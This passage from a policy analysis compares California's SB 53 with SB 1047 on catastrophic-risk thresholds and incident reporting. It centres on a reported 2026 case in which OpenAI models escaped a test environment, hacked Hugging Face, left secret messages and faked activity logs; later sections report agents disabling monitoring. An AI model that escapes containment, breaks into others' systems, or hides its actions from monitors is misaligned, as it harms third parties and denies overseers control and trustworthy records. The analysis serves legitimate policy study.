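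That is a good argument for including weapons. It is weaker for theft and extortion, which many people commit without expertise, and it hardly fits evasion of control, because a search engine has no comparable ability. It also has no bearing on the numerical thresholds, because whether a kind of harm is new does not determine its size. Until the September amendments, the definition did not contain a marginal-risk test. The closest thing to one is the exclusion for public information, which was added as a concession to opponents.

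The word "catastrophic" entered the definition three weeks after the report came out, but the passages that staff quoted to explain the definition do not use the word. It was already common in the debate, and both Wiener and Newsom had spoken of "catastrophic harm" in 2024. The bill needed Newsom's signature, which was an obvious reason to use his vocabulary, though no one seems to have given that reason.

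### The definitions compared

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 8 draft | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage (not for weapons) | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, leaving out equity value |
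| Linked events | Can add up | Can add up, as a scheme or course of conduct | Single incident only |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure; the model conducts them or gives precise instructions | On any target; the model conducts them or assists | On any target; no meaningful human oversight |
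| Crimes by a model | Limited human oversight; any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Limited human intervention; extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Evading control | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Catch-all | Yes | No | No |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | No exclusion | Excluded if accessible in substantially similar form |

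Invented cases make the differences easier to see. For SB 53, the cases assume that the developer could have foreseen a material risk of each event.

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a frontier model to write malware and plan an attack on an electricity company. He picks the targets and approves every step, and the attack destroys $1.2 billion of equipment. SB 1047 would have covered this if the model's help amounted to precise instructions, and the July draft covered it as assistance. The enacted law probably does not, because a person supervised the attack and the model did what its user wanted. The law might apply if he had given the model a one-sentence instruction and left it to work unsupervised, since it is doubtful that one sentence is "meaningful" oversight.

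In the next case, a model acting without supervision takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 bank accounts over eight months, $1.2 billion in total. This would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 and a course of conduct under the July draft. Under the enacted law, it is probably 60,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. The Attorney General could argue that one continuous operation is one incident, but a court would notice that legislators had removed the "course of conduct" wording. The argument would be much stronger if the model emptied all the accounts in one night through one software flaw.

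Suppose that an unsupervised model breaks into a retail chain and publishes its executives' emails. The repairs cost $5 million, and the company's shares lose $2 billion in value. It is uncertain whether the $2 billion would count under SB 1047, which left "damage" undefined. The July draft is also uncertain, because a share is a right in property but a fall in its price is not obviously damage to that right. The enacted law counts only the $5 million.

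Finally, an unsupervised model takes over the controls of a chemical plant and releases chlorine, killing 40 people and seriously injuring 15. A court would very likely have considered this "mass casualties" under SB 1047. The total of 55 falls short of the July draft's threshold of 100. The enacted law covers the incident because it counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total is more than 50. Anyone relying on the "50 deaths" paraphrase would wrongly conclude that the law does not apply.

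### Wider or narrower

SB 53's definition is wider than SB 1047's for weapons, because property damage now counts and the model only has to contribute to the harm. It is also wider for models that escape control. It is mostly narrower for hacking and theft, although it covers more targets. The most important omission is cyberattacks directed by humans, since a criminal who uses a model as a tool is at least as obvious a threat as a model that attacks by itself.

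The two bills' casualty thresholds cannot be compared by size because SB 1047 gave no number, but SB 53's is much easier to apply. If a nerve-agent attack killed eight people and seriously injured forty, it would be three victims short of SB 53's casualty threshold, whereas it would have been unclear whether the attack met SB 1047's.

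## What "catastrophic risk" triggers, and the 2026 Hugging Face case

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A disaster-sized threshold suits most of them fairly well, but it worked badly for incident reports in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked another company and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### Planning and disclosure

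The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the enacted text on AGORA, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets these topics, but the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. It must then follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that thinks an unsupervised model could never steal $1 billion in a single incident can cover theft only briefly.

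Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A model that stays inside the company needs no report, however capable it is, because the duty begins only when a third party gets access for a purpose other than developing or evaluating the model.

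Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they notify the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule. OES must limit access to staff who need the information. The law expressly lets the agency pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not mention these summaries.

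SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

Whistleblower protection depends on the same term. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. An engineer who learned that her company's agents had been breaking into small websites would have this protection only if she had reason to think that the break-ins pointed to a much larger danger, or that the company had violated SB 53 in some other way.

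### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to OES. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
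- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first three require actual harm, but in very different amounts. One injury is enough if thieves have taken the weights or the developer has lost control of the model. A catastrophic risk materializes only when a disaster happens at the full scale the definition requires. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it. Nor would the developer have to report a model that escaped its control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

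Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 10 hearing, omits deception and describes the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages. It also describes the law as applying to developers with revenues above $500 million, although the reporting duty covers smaller frontier developers too.

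If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not widen the duty to report. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary.

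### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

Within days, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the incident with the four categories. They ruled out the three that require harm, since nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. They thought each part of the test for the fourth, deception, was uncertain.

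The first uncertainty was whether the models had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception strengthened in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is fairly clearly a deceptive technique, at least if the developer relies on the log for monitoring.

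The exception for evaluations probably did not apply. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to tempt models into deceiving their developer or attacking a bystander. Mission Local described the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation," which makes the exception sound much wider than it is.

Arnold and Llerena thought "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest part to satisfy. A break-in with no injuries and limited losses is far less severe than a catastrophe, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential damage somewhat. Hugging Face said that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, though much more slowly.

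There is a decent argument that the incident did bear on catastrophic risk. Unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control are two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists, and OpenAI's models had just done both. The deception category also depends on whether the risk has increased, so the small size of the actual loss does not settle the question. In an August article quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. After publishing that, OpenAI would have some trouble arguing that the incident revealed nothing about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so it is unclear whether to compare the new models with older ones or with what OpenAI had previously believed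 about them.

OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not quote him on which part of the definition the hack failed to meet. He spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs, so his conclusion was easier to defend then than it would have been in September.

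An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true. If a criminal tricks OpenAI's payroll department into revealing a password, California has little reason to treat the incident as an AI safety matter. But the statement does not answer the main complaint, because an attack on a third party by an AI company's own models is much closer to what the law was about.

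Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterward, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

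Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because several things could trigger the bill. He is probably right about the bill's reporting duty.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The final text listed the ways this could happen, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face incident fits both descriptions, and the state would not have needed to show deception or injury.

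But the state would still have had to show an increased risk of disaster, which is also the hardest part of SB 53's test. An official who saw no such increase under SB 53 could have reached the same conclusion under SB 1047. SB 1047's test was easier to meet, because the increase did not have to be material, and the definition of critical harm had a lower damage threshold and counted the combined damage from related attacks on critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, but models that can break into one well-defended company may well be able to break into a power company.

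SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably risky models would not have applied, because it exempted evaluations and the models escaped during one. But if OpenAI had breached the bill's other duties and the breach had led to theft or property harm at Hugging Face, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty.

Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take further steps to prevent such incidents. It is unclear whether an audit would have caught this one. But the METR and Redwood Research investigators had access only because OpenAI allowed it. They could examine just 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. An auditor required by law would have had less reason to accept such terms.

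Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret the request. Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

### A disaster threshold for a reporting rule

A high threshold makes sense for expensive duties, such as testing a model for catastrophic risk. Testing takes specialists and computing time, and a developer cannot test for every conceivable harm. An incident report under SB 53 contains a date and a few paragraphs, so cost is a much weaker reason to require reports only for disasters.

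Arnold and Llerena argue that the threshold defeats the purpose of reporting, because the government will already know by the time a model has caused mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The deception category has a related problem, because a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk has grown before it has to report anything. An investigation should answer those questions after the report arrives.

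Under this proposal, companies would have to report events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, evidence of advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would have to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. The narrower categories in current laws would then apply only to more burdensome disclosures.

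A broad reporting rule could overwhelm a state agency with trivial reports, such as one for every agent that opened the wrong file, and discourage companies from looking for problems they would then have to disclose. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting has drawbacks. They suggest periodic or aggregated reports for less urgent events, and a brief initial notice when a company is still dealing with an emergency. They also want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by doing worse assessments.

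They also propose letting regulators adjust the reporting rules as they learn which incidents matter. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53's definitions covers neither "critical safety incident" nor "catastrophic risk."

The law's wider purpose supports their case. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The report, co-written by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's 2024 expert group, concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

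In July the state got some of that information only because OpenAI chose to publish it. Voluntary disclosure is not a dependable substitute. Mission Local noted that Reuters had connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to improve cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. By serious incidents, it meant conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

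This wording has no casualty count or dollar figure, and "could" means that an attack need not succeed. It would clearly have covered the Hugging Face incident. But extending the law to unreleased models would not have been enough by itself to cover the incident, since SB 53's incident rule already applied to them. That rule did not apply to OpenAI because of the kind and severity of harm the rule requires.

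OpenAI's proposed wording is also narrow, because it covers only threats to third parties. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that did this without touching another company's systems would fall outside the proposed wording. SB 53's existing deception category might cover it, but only if the agent had used deception and the state could show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

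*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find monitoring harder to afford. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs as large firms could. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. His objection applies mainly to continuous monitoring and stronger security, which are expensive, and much less to a duty to send the state a short report.

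### The state's response

On September 18 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including an updated definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" that large developers had recently reported. This suggests that the existing definition had missed them. Newsom did not ask for a new definition of catastrophic risk, and the order did not mention the existing definition's thresholds. He did ask about a "kill switch" for frontier models, which was part of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

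The term "loss of control" may cause new arguments. For example, OpenAI could say that it never fully lost control of models running on its own computers, while Hugging Face might disagree. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that the term was hard to define. They thought loss of control should be sufficient but not necessary to require a report.

The recommendations came out on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release, lists wider incident reporting alongside state safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, but gives no new definition of a reportable incident. Newsweek reported that the deadline for most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, while companies would still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks". A shorter deadline would have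 made no difference in July, because OES had decided that there was nothing to report. Under SB 53, once an event counts as a critical safety incident, an imminent risk to one person's life is enough to start the 24-hour deadline. The phrase "catastrophic risks" may just be shorthand, but if it kept its statutory meaning in the new rule, the emergency duty would become narrower.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16, without waiting for an amendment, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, as Boone reported. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Public nuisance law has no threshold comparable to SB 53's, so Bonta can pursue the nuisance claim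 even if OES was right about SB 53.

*Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by December 1, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised in November to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

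New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Both therefore adopted California's casualty and damage thresholds and its deception test. The uncertainty over the Hugging Face incident is the same under all three definitions. If California amends its definition, companies could have to report an incident there but not in the other two states.

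Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule, OES may let developers follow it instead of California's under SB 53, provided its standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal rule would not have to use the same thresholds or require developers to send their reports to California.
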